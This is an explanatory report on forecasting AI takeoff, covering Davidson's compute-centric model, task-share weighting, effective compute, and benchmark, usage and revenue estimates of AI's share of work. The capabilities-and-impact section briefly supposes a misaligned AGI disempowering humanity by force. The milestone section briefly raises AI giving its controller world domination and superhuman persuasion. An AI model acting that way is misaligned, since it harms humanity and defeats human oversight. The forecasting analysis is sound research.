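# Translating AI takeoff milestones into task shares, compute and economic growth

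## Takeoff milestones and the quantities a model can compute

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from a useful tool to a technology that could do most or all of the mental work in an economy. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from one specified level of capability or impact to a higher one. A one-month takeoff would be fast, and a fifty-year takeoff would be slow. A fast takeoff leaves governments and AI developers little time to react to early signs of danger, and researchers little time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do great harm.

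The AI milestones people care about are mostly qualitative. A strategist might ask how long it will take to get from AI that convinces a third of world leaders of its importance to AI that gives its controller a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough for complete world domination. A forecasting model has no variable for either milestone, only for quantities such as dollars, chips, workers and output. Someone therefore has to restate each milestone as a number the model computes, such as a share of tasks or a rate of economic growth, and a bad restatement spoils the forecast even if the model is good.

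Much of the method for translating takeoff milestones into quantities a model can compute comes from Tom Davidson's work for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson asked how many years would pass between AI being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of work that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts, but turning the wrench does not. AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and would take at most a year of engineering and workflow changes at an organisation that made it a priority. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as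 well as a human professional.

Forecasters have to state the start and end of "takeoff" each time, because the word also has an older meaning, the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review with text drafted by language models and checked by researchers, describes Davidson's takeoff in roughly that older sense. His headline figures, however, cover a period that ends at about human-level AI.

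### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Capabilities takeoff concerns what AI could do, while impact takeoff concerns what it has changed in the world. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* loosely describes capabilities takeoff as the time from significantly capable AI to billions of AGIs. Impact takeoff starts when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world GDP and ends with a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth.

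Capabilities takeoff can be faster or slower than impact takeoff. It is faster if capabilities improve quickly while regulation and safety concerns keep AI out of the economy, and these barriers give way only over decades. The reverse happens if better AI spreads faster than weaker AI did. For example, suppose AI capable of 20% of tasks takes four years to spread, and AI capable of all tasks arrives five years after the first AI arrived and spreads in one year. Capabilities takeoff then lasts five years and impact takeoff two. In the report's extreme case, regulation holds AI's economic effect near zero until a misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, disempowers humanity by force.

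In a shorter post with almost the same title as his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that AI capabilities would take about three years to go from 20% to 100% of tasks. If AI is aligned, he expected deployment to take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95%, because computers and the internet took decades to show up in growth figures, workers and firms that face replacement will resist it, and people will hesitate to hand decisions to machines even with good evidence that the machines are safe. He held this view weakly, since laboratories might keep their best systems internal to speed up their own research and then release superhuman AI all at once, and such AI might persuade regulators to allow it. Within AI research, where regulation has less effect, he expected impact to follow capability closely.

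Sarma and colleagues place a deployment stage between the existence of a capability and its effect on society. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. They cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Deployment is unlikely to account for the whole 69-year gap, because the electrification of American factories, which they use as a historical comparison, took two to four decades to raise productivity across the sector. They also attribute part of the gap to how the survey questions were framed.

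The economic record so far is at least consistent with impact trailing capability. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that investment in data centres was climbing sharply and adoption was growing fast, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and the effect on aggregate productivity growth looked small. They completed most of the analysis at the Federal Reserve Board in June 2026. The OECD's chief economist likewise described "a large gap between exposure and actual use" at a Reuters forum, as quoted in Financial Express' *How AI could boost global growth*.

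Small productivity gains could reflect slow adoption, but they could also mean that AI cannot yet readily perform much of the work it seems to handle in tests. Productivity statistics alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The same ambiguity affects an inference Davidson made in 2023, when he took estimates of the AI market at $10–100 billion as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. That inference works only if the lag between AI's capabilities and their economic impact is short.

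### From a milestone to a number

The *Takeoff speeds report* offers no direct forecast of strategic milestones. A forecaster must first map them onto something that the model calculates, and it names four candidates:

- The growth rate of GDP.
- The share of 2020 cognitive tasks that AI has automated, with each task weighted by what people earned for it. AI can *perform* a task if it is capable enough. It can *automate* the task only if enough copies can also run to replace everyone doing it.
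- The number of AGIs that the available computers can run at once. Davidson likes the year in which the world could run ten billion, as a sign that AI's collective cognitive ability has significantly passed humanity's.
- The multiplier on cognitive output, which compares the progress that people and AI make together with what the same people would make alone. If 500 researchers with AI get as much done in a month as 1,000 would without it, the multiplier is two.

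Any other quantity in the model could be added to the list. Some milestones are easy to express in these quantities. Davidson says his framework can predict when AI could readily add $10 trillion a year to GDP, when it could readily automate 30% of research and development, or when GDP is growing at 30% a year. It cannot predict when AI will have situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and its circumstances) or be superhuman at persuasion, though he thinks these plausibly correlate with things it can predict.

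The $10 trillion figure is easy to translate. World GDP was about $100 trillion, roughly half of it went to labour, and 20% of that half is $10 trillion. This is a capability milestone because the amount is what AI *could* add if organisations deployed it wherever that was profitable. The gain appearing in national accounts is a different and probably later event. Davidson expects the time from that later event to AI that could kill everyone to be many years shorter than his model implies, and thinks such AI could even come first.

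A persuasion milestone can't be calculated this way. A task share gives the amount of paid work that AI can do but doesn't specify which work, so two systems at 30% might differ completely in their ability to deceive. A forecaster can guess the task share at which superhuman persuasion arrives but can't derive it from the model.

### Effective compute and the Full Takeoff Model

To forecast a task share, one needs a measure of progress that runs underneath it. Davidson uses effective compute: the physical compute that goes into training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year, here 2020. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. If algorithms of 2025 get as much from one FLOP as those of 2020 got from ten, a training run of the same physical size counts for ten times as much. For the largest training run,

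effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Forecasters measure compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the numbers are so large. An increase from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP is three orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a later model of AI and the economy, also uses effective compute. It acknowledges that this measure reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension, although a given improvement may be worth more at one scale of computation than at another.

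The Full Takeoff Model is Davidson's simulation of what happens as effective compute grows. It runs in a circle:

training compute → share of tasks AI can perform → faster research and higher GDP → better algorithms, cheaper computation and more money → more training compute

At each step in time, the effective compute of the largest training run determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. If there are enough chips to run the copies, AI takes over those tasks in both ordinary production and research on chips and algorithms. This raises output and speeds up research, so the world can spend more on training, each dollar buys more FLOP, and better algorithms make each FLOP more effective. The calculation then repeats with a larger training run. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* represents this process with three production functions, which calculate output from labour,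 capital and effective compute. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. The model takes the amount of human labour as given. Epoch AI, a research organisation, wrote the code. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduces a public version in which visitors can enter their own assumptions.

The model has no lag between developing AI and deploying it, so its GDP figures show how fast the economy would grow if it took up every profitable use of AI at once. Davidson regards these growth rates as too high. They are closer to a forecast of AI capabilities, expressed in economic units, than to a forecast of AI's economic impact.

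*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) describes each link in a feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop, so one low elasticity weakens the whole loop. A rough calibration on existing data suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although they seem to be strengthening. The paper also separates narrow from broad capabilities, since AI could get better at benchmarks of AI research without getting better at wider economic work. In Davidson's model, research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than other tasks, but the same effective compute drives the automation of both.

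Later models keep different parts of the feedback loop. *GATE* keeps all of it, from investment through automation to output and back to investment. The *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) leaves out the automation of the general economy and concentrates on AI research. It also notes that compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson assumed. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, also concentrates on AI research, but cuts the update's 33 parameters to eight. METR lists two key uncertainties, which are how effective compute relates to the percentage of real tasks automated and how to measure algorithmic progress.

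Forecasters using the newer models still have to translate milestones into quantities the models can compute. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the December model, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Training runs don't measure this directly, so the forecasters guess how long a coding task such an AI could complete, measured in the time a person would need. They then use METR's measurements of such task lengths to set the effective compute required. The measured trend supports the conversion to compute, but the choice of task length is still a judgement.

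### Growth rates and doubling times

Writers on takeoff use growth rates and doubling times interchangeably. A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years and grows tenfold in ln 10 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth rate | Doubling time, annual growth | Tenfold growth, annual growth | Doubling time, instantaneous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 78 years | 23 years |
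| 5% | about 14 years | 47 years | 14 years |
| 20% | about 3.8 years | 12.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 3.3 years | 0.7 years |

World GDP has recently grown at about 3% a year, and the climb from 5% to 20% is one of Davidson's measures of impact takeoff. The last column is there because he reports growth as an instantaneous rate. At an instantaneous rate *g*, a quantity multiplies by *e*^(*gt*) over *t* years and doubles in ln 2 / *g* years. These rates are convenient because the product of several quantities grows at the sum of their growth rates.

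In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending on training grows at 30%, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%, so effective compute grows at 110%. These rates are continuously compounded, so effective compute triples every year and grows by six orders of magnitude in 12.6 years. Reading the 110% as ordinary annual growth would give slightly more than a doubling each year, and 18.6 years for the same increase. The two conventions give nearly the same result when growth is as low as 3%.

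### Forecasting against observing

Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff, but he trusts forecasts of capability more. Forecasting impact requires a forecast of capability plus assumptions about how much a shortage of equipment and physical labour holds AI back, what regulators do, and how much tedious work it takes to fit AI into a firm. The right assumptions may also differ by field. For example, a lack of machinery could greatly slow technological progress without stopping AGI from giving its owner a military advantage.

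Economists' forecasts can depend heavily on such inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both used the same formula for AI's effect on total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), but they reached very different conclusions because they used different numbers in it.

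Impact is easier to observe than capability. Statistical offices publish GDP, while nobody publishes the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform, and the *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that its capability quantities may turn out to be artefacts of a growth model. But changes in GDP arrive late, possibly after AI has developed dangerous capabilities. GDP can also fail to track capability. Going from 100 billion to a trillion AGIs might raise GDP by much less than double, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house.

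Training compute is easier to observe than capability, so some policy frameworks use it as a threshold. Sarma and colleagues call it crude because the same compute can yield different capabilities, developers can game a threshold, and the key figures are often proprietary. Task shares, the number of AGIs that can be run, and research multipliers lie between compute as the input and GDP as the output, and for now forecasters have to infer them from one or the other.

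## Expressing AI capability as a share of cognitive tasks

Davidson expresses AI capability as a percentage. He splits every job into tasks, weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020, and adds up the weights of the tasks that AI can readily perform. An AI that reaches 100% on this measure is AGI.

### The weights

A task can be as ordinary as proofreading a document, checking a mathematical proof or giving medical advice. Each of these contains smaller tasks, and the *Takeoff speeds report* works in principle with the smallest ones. At that level AI either performs a task or doesn't, so nobody has to score half-finished work. The weight of a task *T* is

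weight of *T* = (what all people together earn while doing *T*) ÷ (what all people together earn)

where a person's earnings from a task are the hours spent on it multiplied by hourly pay. AI's share of cognitive tasks is the sum of the weights of every task it can readily perform.

Suppose an economy consists of a lawyer who earns $100 an hour and an assistant who earns $25 an hour. Each works 40 hours a week, so together they earn $5,000 a week.

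| Task | Assistant's hours | Lawyer's hours | Earnings | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 20 | 5 | $1,000 | 20% |
| Keeping records | 20 | 0 | $500 | 10% |
| Advising clients | 0 | 35 | $3,500 | 70% |

An AI that can readily draft letters and keep records performs 30% of the tasks in this economy. Counting hours instead would give 56%, and simply counting tasks would give 67%. All three figures describe the same AI, so a claim about the percentage of work that AI can do means little unless it states how the work was counted.

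Weighting tasks by pay makes an hour of a New York lawyer's work count for as much as many hours of clerical work in a poor country, and gives unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, no weight. This suits a model of GDP, which also leaves out unpaid work. But it is a poor guide to how many people could lose their jobs, since in the example the assistant's entire job falls within the 30%.

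The word "readily" also limits which tasks count. If an AI could process insurance claims only after the insurer had spent three years rebuilding its records, it couldn't readily perform that task. If the rebuilding took six months and paid for itself, the AI could, even if no insurer had started. Firms may therefore use AI for a much smaller share of tasks than it can readily perform. The condition covers engineering and workflow but doesn't mention the law. Davidson treats regulation as a delay to AI's impact, so a task that the law reserves for a licensed professional presumably still counts as one AI can perform.

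### Performing a task and automating it

Davidson imagines an AI that can perform 50% of cognitive tasks, but with only enough computing power in the world to run one copy. People would still do almost all the work, so he distinguishes the share of tasks AI can perform from the share it could automate. A single copy is enough for AGI to exist, but full automation of cognitive work requires enough copies for the whole economy.

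Even in a less extreme case, the share of tasks AI can perform may differ from the share it could automate. Suppose 1,000 equally paid workers are spread evenly over 100 tasks, with ten workers on each. AI can perform 50 of the tasks, and one copy does as much as one worker, but the available chips can run only 100 copies. Those copies can replace everyone at ten tasks, so AI could automate 10% of the tasks even though it can perform 50% of them.

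Automating each further task then takes slightly more copies, because the workers whom AI replaces move to the remaining tasks. In the example, 1,000 people now share 90 tasks, or about 11 people per task, so automating the next one takes 11 copies instead of ten. The *Takeoff speeds report* defines replacement by output. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones before it replaces them at email. If people who used to write emails have moved to programming, replacing everyone at programming takes more copies than before.

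Davidson reports his headline takeoff speeds in terms of automation but found that this choice of measure rarely changes them by as much as a year. In most of his simulations, the world has plenty of chips to run a capable AI by the time it has enough to train one. The exception is if AGI takes little compute to train, since it could then arrive while chips to run it are still scarce. The 10% in the example depends on an assumed number of copies, which has to be calculated separately.

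### Converting a share into dollars

People find it hard to picture 1% of cognitive tasks, so Davidson converts the share into money. The calculation that turned 20% of tasks into $10 trillion a year works for any share. Labour's half of world GDP was about $50 trillion when he wrote, which gives

value of the work AI could do ≈ share of tasks × $50 trillion a year

One per cent of tasks is then worth about $0.5 trillion a year, valued at the wages people received for the work. This figure needs updating as the economy grows. At a world GDP of $120 trillion, it would be $0.6 trillion.

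Davidson notes that the $10 trillion estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the $50 trillion in pay covers physical as well as mental effort, and AI without robots would replace only the mental part. If physical effort accounted for 30% of pay, 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth $7 trillion. The estimate could be too low because AI would probably produce more at each task than the people it replaced, since it would be cheaper to run, and the extra output would speed up investment and technical progress. Davidson doesn't calculate the net effect of these errors, so the $10 trillion is only a rough estimate.

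He chose 20% as the start of takeoff for practical reasons and calls the choice fairly arbitrary. At 5%, or $2.5 trillion a year, a single success such as self-driving vehicles could account for much of the total, even if AI were of little use elsewhere. At 50%, or $25 trillion, AI might already be transforming the economy, so measuring from that point would miss much of the takeoff. At 20%, AI has to be useful in many kinds of work but still can't do most work.

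An arbitrary starting point for takeoff is a problem only when people compare forecasts that use different ones. The same simulation run shows a longer takeoff when measured from 5% of cognitive tasks than from 20%, even though the simulated events are identical.

### Difficulties with the definition

In the footnotes to the version Open Philanthropy published, Davidson concedes that the share will be hard to measure and that it leaves several questions open. One is how to account for new tasks, which people keep inventing and which AI will help them invent. Suppose that by 2035 AI can perform half of the tasks of 2020, but tasks that didn't exist in 2020 bring in 30% of everyone's earnings and AI can't do any of them. AI's share is then 50% using the 2020 weights but 35% using the 2035 weights.

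Keeping the old weights makes the measure comparable from year to year, which a forecast needs, but the measure gradually stops reflecting the current economy. This matters most in the middle of the scale. The top of the scale means the same thing in any year, because AGI can by definition do virtually any cognitive task that a human can, including tasks nobody has thought of yet.

Automated work also tends to shrink as a share of spending, because as it becomes cheaper, more of people's money goes to work that hasn't. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Suppose tasks with 20% of the spending become 90% cheaper, and people buy twice as much of them. Spending on those tasks falls from 20 to 4, total spending falls from 100 to 84, and the automated tasks now make up about 5% of it. Judged by current spending alone, AI would appear to do 5% of the work, although it does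 20% by the 2020 weights. Davidson replies that the $10 trillion refers to the gain in total GDP, wherever people spend it. That preserves the dollar conversion, but anyone who inferred AI's share of tasks from the size of the AI industry would still be misled.

The cost of running the AI is a harder problem, because the definition partly ignores it. "Readily" requires the engineering and workflow changes to be profitable, but Davidson leaves out the running cost because he expects it to be small. When he wrote, renting an A100, a common AI chip, cost $1 an hour. An A100 performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a standard estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so matching the brain's computation cost about $10 an hour. He expected this cost to keep falling, so that by the time AI could do a task, it would be cheaper than a person for nearly any task.

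He adds that heavy demand for chips could push the price back up and that AI might be very expensive to run when it first manages a valuable task. In that case, he says, the date when automation becomes profitable is more meaningful than the date when AI first succeeds. Current prices illustrate how AI could be able to do a task but cost too much to use. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for its flagship model, lists $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) and $50 per million output tokens (those it writes). At those rates, a long assignment that used five million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost $100, without any discount for reused text. That is much less than a week of a lawyer's time would cost, but more than the $60 cost of two hours of work at $30 an hour.

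But the price of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If office work followed the same path, the $100 assignment would cost about $8 a year later. AI's share of tasks could therefore rise considerably even if AI gained no new abilities, so estimates of that share should include the price at which they hold.

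Finally, the share of a job's tasks that AI can perform does not determine how many workers it can replace. Davidson cites Brynjolfsson (2018), who found that most occupations include some tasks that machine learning could automate, that few occupations could be automated completely, and that the gains usually require redesigning the job. If AI can perform nine of a job's ten equally paid tasks, its task share is 90%. An employer with ten workers in that job might need only one, who would do the tenth task for all of them. But if the tenth task is being on site when a customer calls, the employer may still need all ten.

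A capability test can go wrong in the same way. An AI that completes each step of a 20-step job correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors and nobody to correct them, finishes the whole job correctly only 36% of the time. Davidson's smallest-task approach could account for this if checking work, handing it over and noticing mistakes were all listed as separate tasks, but lists of work tasks are rarely that detailed. He also admits that his model ignores links between neighbouring tasks. Whether AI can do one task may depend on whether someone has already automated another. For example, it may struggle to read a supplier's handwritten invoices but have no trouble once the supplier's own AI writes them.

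The share can still be used as a variable in a model, but these problems mean that two careful people could report different shares for the same AI. Attempts to measure the share in 2025 and 2026 have produced numbers that differ by a factor of more than fifty.

### Testing AI on samples of work

The most direct way to measure what AI can do is to give it real work and ask professionals to judge the result. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, takes this approach. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it selects the occupations with the largest total pay among those that are mostly digital, meaning that at least 60% of their tasks are done on a computer. The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and a language model classified them as digital or non-digital. Workers in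 the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with the human's, without knowing which was which, and said which they preferred. The blinding was imperfect because some models have a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

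Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested in 2025, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's September tables for GPT-6 Astra no longer include GDPval.

The newest results come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of the benchmark on the same tasks. It gives models a browser and a command line, compares their work in pairs, and turns the outcomes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 led the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866, on a table that includes models from as late as November 2026. Two other models were within ten points, well inside the margin of error. The scale sets one AI model at 1600, and by the usual Elo formula, a lead of 266 points means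 winning about 82% of comparisons with that model. The results don't include a win rate against human professionals, so they can't be converted into a share of tasks that AI does as well as people.

The judge may have changed too. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes an earlier version of this test in which a Gemini model picked the winner. Patwardhan and colleagues had also trained an AI grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. An AI grader is therefore a decent substitute for human experts when ranking models. The human judgements also involve a good deal of taste, since two experts looking at the same pair disagreed more than a quarter of the time.

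A naive way to convert the GDPval score into Davidson's share is to multiply it by the fraction of US labour income earned by the 44 occupations GDPval covers. That fraction is about a fifth if half of the roughly $30 trillion US GDP goes to labour. With a score of 84.9%, the result is 17%, a little below the milestone from which Davidson measures takeoff.

The 17% is almost certainly too high as an estimate of what AI can readily do in those occupations. A score of 84.9% means that experts preferred the AI's product or called it a tie in that share of comparisons. It doesn't mean that an employer could hand over 84.9% of the work, because someone still has to find the failures, and a few may be serious. The test's tasks are also fully specified, whereas people in real work spend much of their time finding out what the client wants and which files matter. Patwardhan and colleagues found that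 the models did worse when the request left out context. They also excluded tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, proprietary software, personal data or talking to other people, so the calculation applies the score to a lot of work that the test didn't sample. However, the calculation also assumes that AI can do nothing in any occupation outside the 44, which is too pessimistic.

Many of GPT-5's failures on the benchmark in 2025 were formatting errors. A general prompt telling the model to check its work, combined with picking the best of four attempts and some better tools, reduced serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files from 86% to 64%. The prompt raised the model's win rate by five percentage points. Davidson's definition allows for cheap adjustments of this sort, so a raw score can understate what AI can "readily" perform.

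Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated savings when an expert tries the model first and does the task themselves if the result isn't good enough. If a task takes an expert seven hours, checking the AI's attempt takes one, and half the attempts are acceptable, the expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours. Under these assumptions, an AI that matches experts half the time saves 36% of their time. The saving is smaller if checking takes longer.

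The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, sets a harder test. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. The average project took a person about 29 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At the index's release in October 2025, the best AI agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. At about the same time, the best model on GDPval won or tied nearly half its comparisons.

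Length alone could explain much of the difference, though the freelance projects also rely more on video, 3D models and specialist software, which AI handled badly in 2025. A 29-hour project is about as long as four GDPval tasks. If an AI had a 47.6% chance of getting each of four such pieces right, and the project needed all four, it would succeed about 5% of the time. At 84.9% for each piece, it would succeed 52% of the time, which suggests that scores on whole projects can climb quickly once the pieces are reliable. Real projects aren't strings of GDPval tasks, so this is an illustration and not a forecast, but it is a good reason to avoid quoting the 2.5% as a description of AI in late 2026.

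Scores on newer tests of longer tasks have risen quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, another test of work on a computer. The best AI still scored well below 100% on both tests, and neither weights its tasks by pay.

### Counting who uses AI

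Data on how people use AI provide a second kind of evidence. The *Anthropic Economic Index* sorts samples of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, by the O*NET task they most resemble. It also separates conversations in which people hand a task over to Claude from those in which they work on it with Claude. In the January 2026 edition, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, up from 36% in the first edition a year earlier.

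If 49% of occupations show some AI use in at least 25% of their tasks, then at least 12% of all tasks show some use, counting every occupation and every task equally. This figure differs from Davidson's share of tasks because it isn't weighted by pay, and it counts a task even if AI does it for only a few people in the occupation or does it badly. It can also be too low, because it covers only one company's products and misses tasks that AI could do but nobody has tried giving it. The index is best at showing where in the economy AI is being used, which a single share can't show.

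The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (August 2026). A firm counts as a user whether one employee writes adverts with a chatbot or software agents handle every customer complaint. The share of all work done by AI is therefore the adoption rate multiplied by the share of work AI does in the firms that use it. The survey measures the adoption rate, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the share of work within those firms. If that share were 2%, AI would do 22% × 2%, or about 0.4%, of work across the economy. If it were 20%, AI would do 4.4%.

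Surveys of workers measure the replacement of human labour slightly more directly than surveys of firms. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said that AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. This is at least some evidence that tasks are moving from people to machines. But the result is a share of workers rather than tasks, so a worker who used to send out one translation a month counts the same as one who used to employ a research assistant.

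### Working backwards from revenue

Revenue needs no judgement about which tasks AI can do. In *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), Axios reported that figure from unnamed sources. Reuters relied on one unnamed source for *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). A run rate takes recent revenue and scales it up to a year, so neither company has necessarily received that much in any twelve months. Added together and divided by the value of all human work, the two figures give

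($70 billion + $65 billion) ÷ $50,000 billion = 0.27%

or roughly 0.3% of cognitive tasks. If both reports were a third too high, the answer would be 0.2%. The quality of the sourcing hardly matters here, because the weak point is the step from revenue to tasks.

The two companies are only part of the market, since Google and the Chinese developers also sell AI and many firms run free models on their own machines. More importantly, customers buy AI because it is worth more to them than it costs. If an accountant pays $20 for work that would have cost $300, only $20 is counted as revenue, but Davidson's conversion should use $300. Competition and falling running costs widen this gap. The price of a given level of performance falls thirteenfold a year, so the amount of work AI does can grow a great deal while revenue stays flat. If AI were worth five times what people pay for it, the 0.3% would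 become about 1.4%. Revenue can also overstate AI's share of tasks, because some of it comes from people who use chatbots for company, entertainment or homework, which replaces no paid labour.

The same sum limits how high the share can plausibly be. For the share to be 20% today, AI would have to be able to add $10 trillion a year, about 74 times what customers pay these two companies. "Readily" means that firms could collect that money within a year of making it a priority. Businesses do leave profitable changes undone, sometimes for decades, as the slow electrification of factories showed. But a higher estimate of the share implies that firms are missing more easy profit, and anyone who proposes a high number should be able to explain why.

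### Why the measures disagree

These measures can give different results for the same work. An AI that receives a complete brief and a folder of files, and writes a tax memo as good as an accountant's, scores a win on GDPval. The accountant's actual assignment also included getting the files from a disorganised client and noticing that two of them contradicted each other, so the AI may fail a test of whole projects like the *Remote Labor Index*. The firm could profitably rebuild its process in four months so that clients upload their files in a standard form. AI can therefore readily perform the task on Davidson's definition, even though the firm hasn't made the change. One junior accountant uses Claude for first drafts, so the task appears in the *Anthropic Economic Index*, and the firm may answer yes when the Census Bureau asks whether it uses AI. Only the accountant's $20 monthly subscription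 appears in AI revenue.

| Measure | Figure | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 84.9% wins or ties (April 2026) | Quality on well-specified digital tasks | Finding context, working with others, the cost of failures |
| *Remote Labor Index* | 2.5% of projects (October 2025) | Whole projects a client would accept | What a year of workflow changes would add |
| *Anthropic Economic Index* | Use in at least a quarter of tasks in 49% of occupations (January 2026) | Which tasks people bring to AI | Pay, quality, and how much of each task AI does |
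| Census survey | 22% of firms (2026) | Whether a firm uses AI at all | How much of the firm's work AI does |
| Revenue | About 0.3% of the value of labour (2026) | What customers pay | Value above the price, and profitable uses nobody has adopted |

The two tests give evidence of whether AI can *perform* tasks, while the other three measures record use or payment, which belong to AI's impact. No measure in the table covers the condition that defines "readily", a year of serious effort by an organisation that wants the change. None covers whether enough copies could run to *automate* the tasks, either. Because they measure different things, the numbers can all be right, but averaging them would be a mistake because the result would not correspond to any defined share of tasks.

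These estimates still narrow the range somewhat. Revenue understates the share, because customers get more value than they pay for and because "readily" includes profitable uses that firms haven't adopted yet. A share above 1% therefore looks likely in late 2026. The 17% from GDPval is probably too high for the work it covers, for the reasons above, although that work accounts for only about a fifth of American labour income. The evidence doesn't favour any particular number between 1% and the high teens, so a forecaster who needs one should run the model with several values.

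The forecast also depends on the starting value. In 2023, Davidson ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen assumptions and discarded any set that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This filter was reasonable when estimates of the whole AI market were at most $100 billion. Two companies together now reportedly exceed that figure, so anyone rerunning the simulations has to choose a looser limit, and that choice affects which assumptions about training compute are kept.

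## Estimating the training compute each task share requires

A forecaster must estimate how much training compute a task share requires before estimating when AI will reach it. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10³² FLOP to train, and AGI would take 10³⁶. He calls the ratio between these figures the effective FLOP gap. Here it is four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible.

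Both figures are far larger than any real training run. The largest publicly known run in July 2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so AGI would have taken some 300 billion times as much. Nobody expects a developer to build AGI that way. The phrase "with 2020 algorithms" only defines the unit of measurement. It means that experts in 2020 could have trained the system if given that much compute and two to five years to experiment with it.

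### From two points to a curve

The AGI figure is based on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, known as Bio Anchors, which estimated training compute mainly by analogy with the human brain. Her median estimate for AI that would raise economic growth about tenfold was 10³⁵ FLOP, and Davidson added one order of magnitude because AGI is harder. Epoch AI's GATE model bases its compute requirement on the same method, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a mixed record. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used one to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

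Davidson calculates the requirement for the 20% point (10³²) by dividing the AGI requirement (10³⁶) by the gap, rather than estimating it separately. Any error in the AGI requirement therefore carries over to the 20% point.

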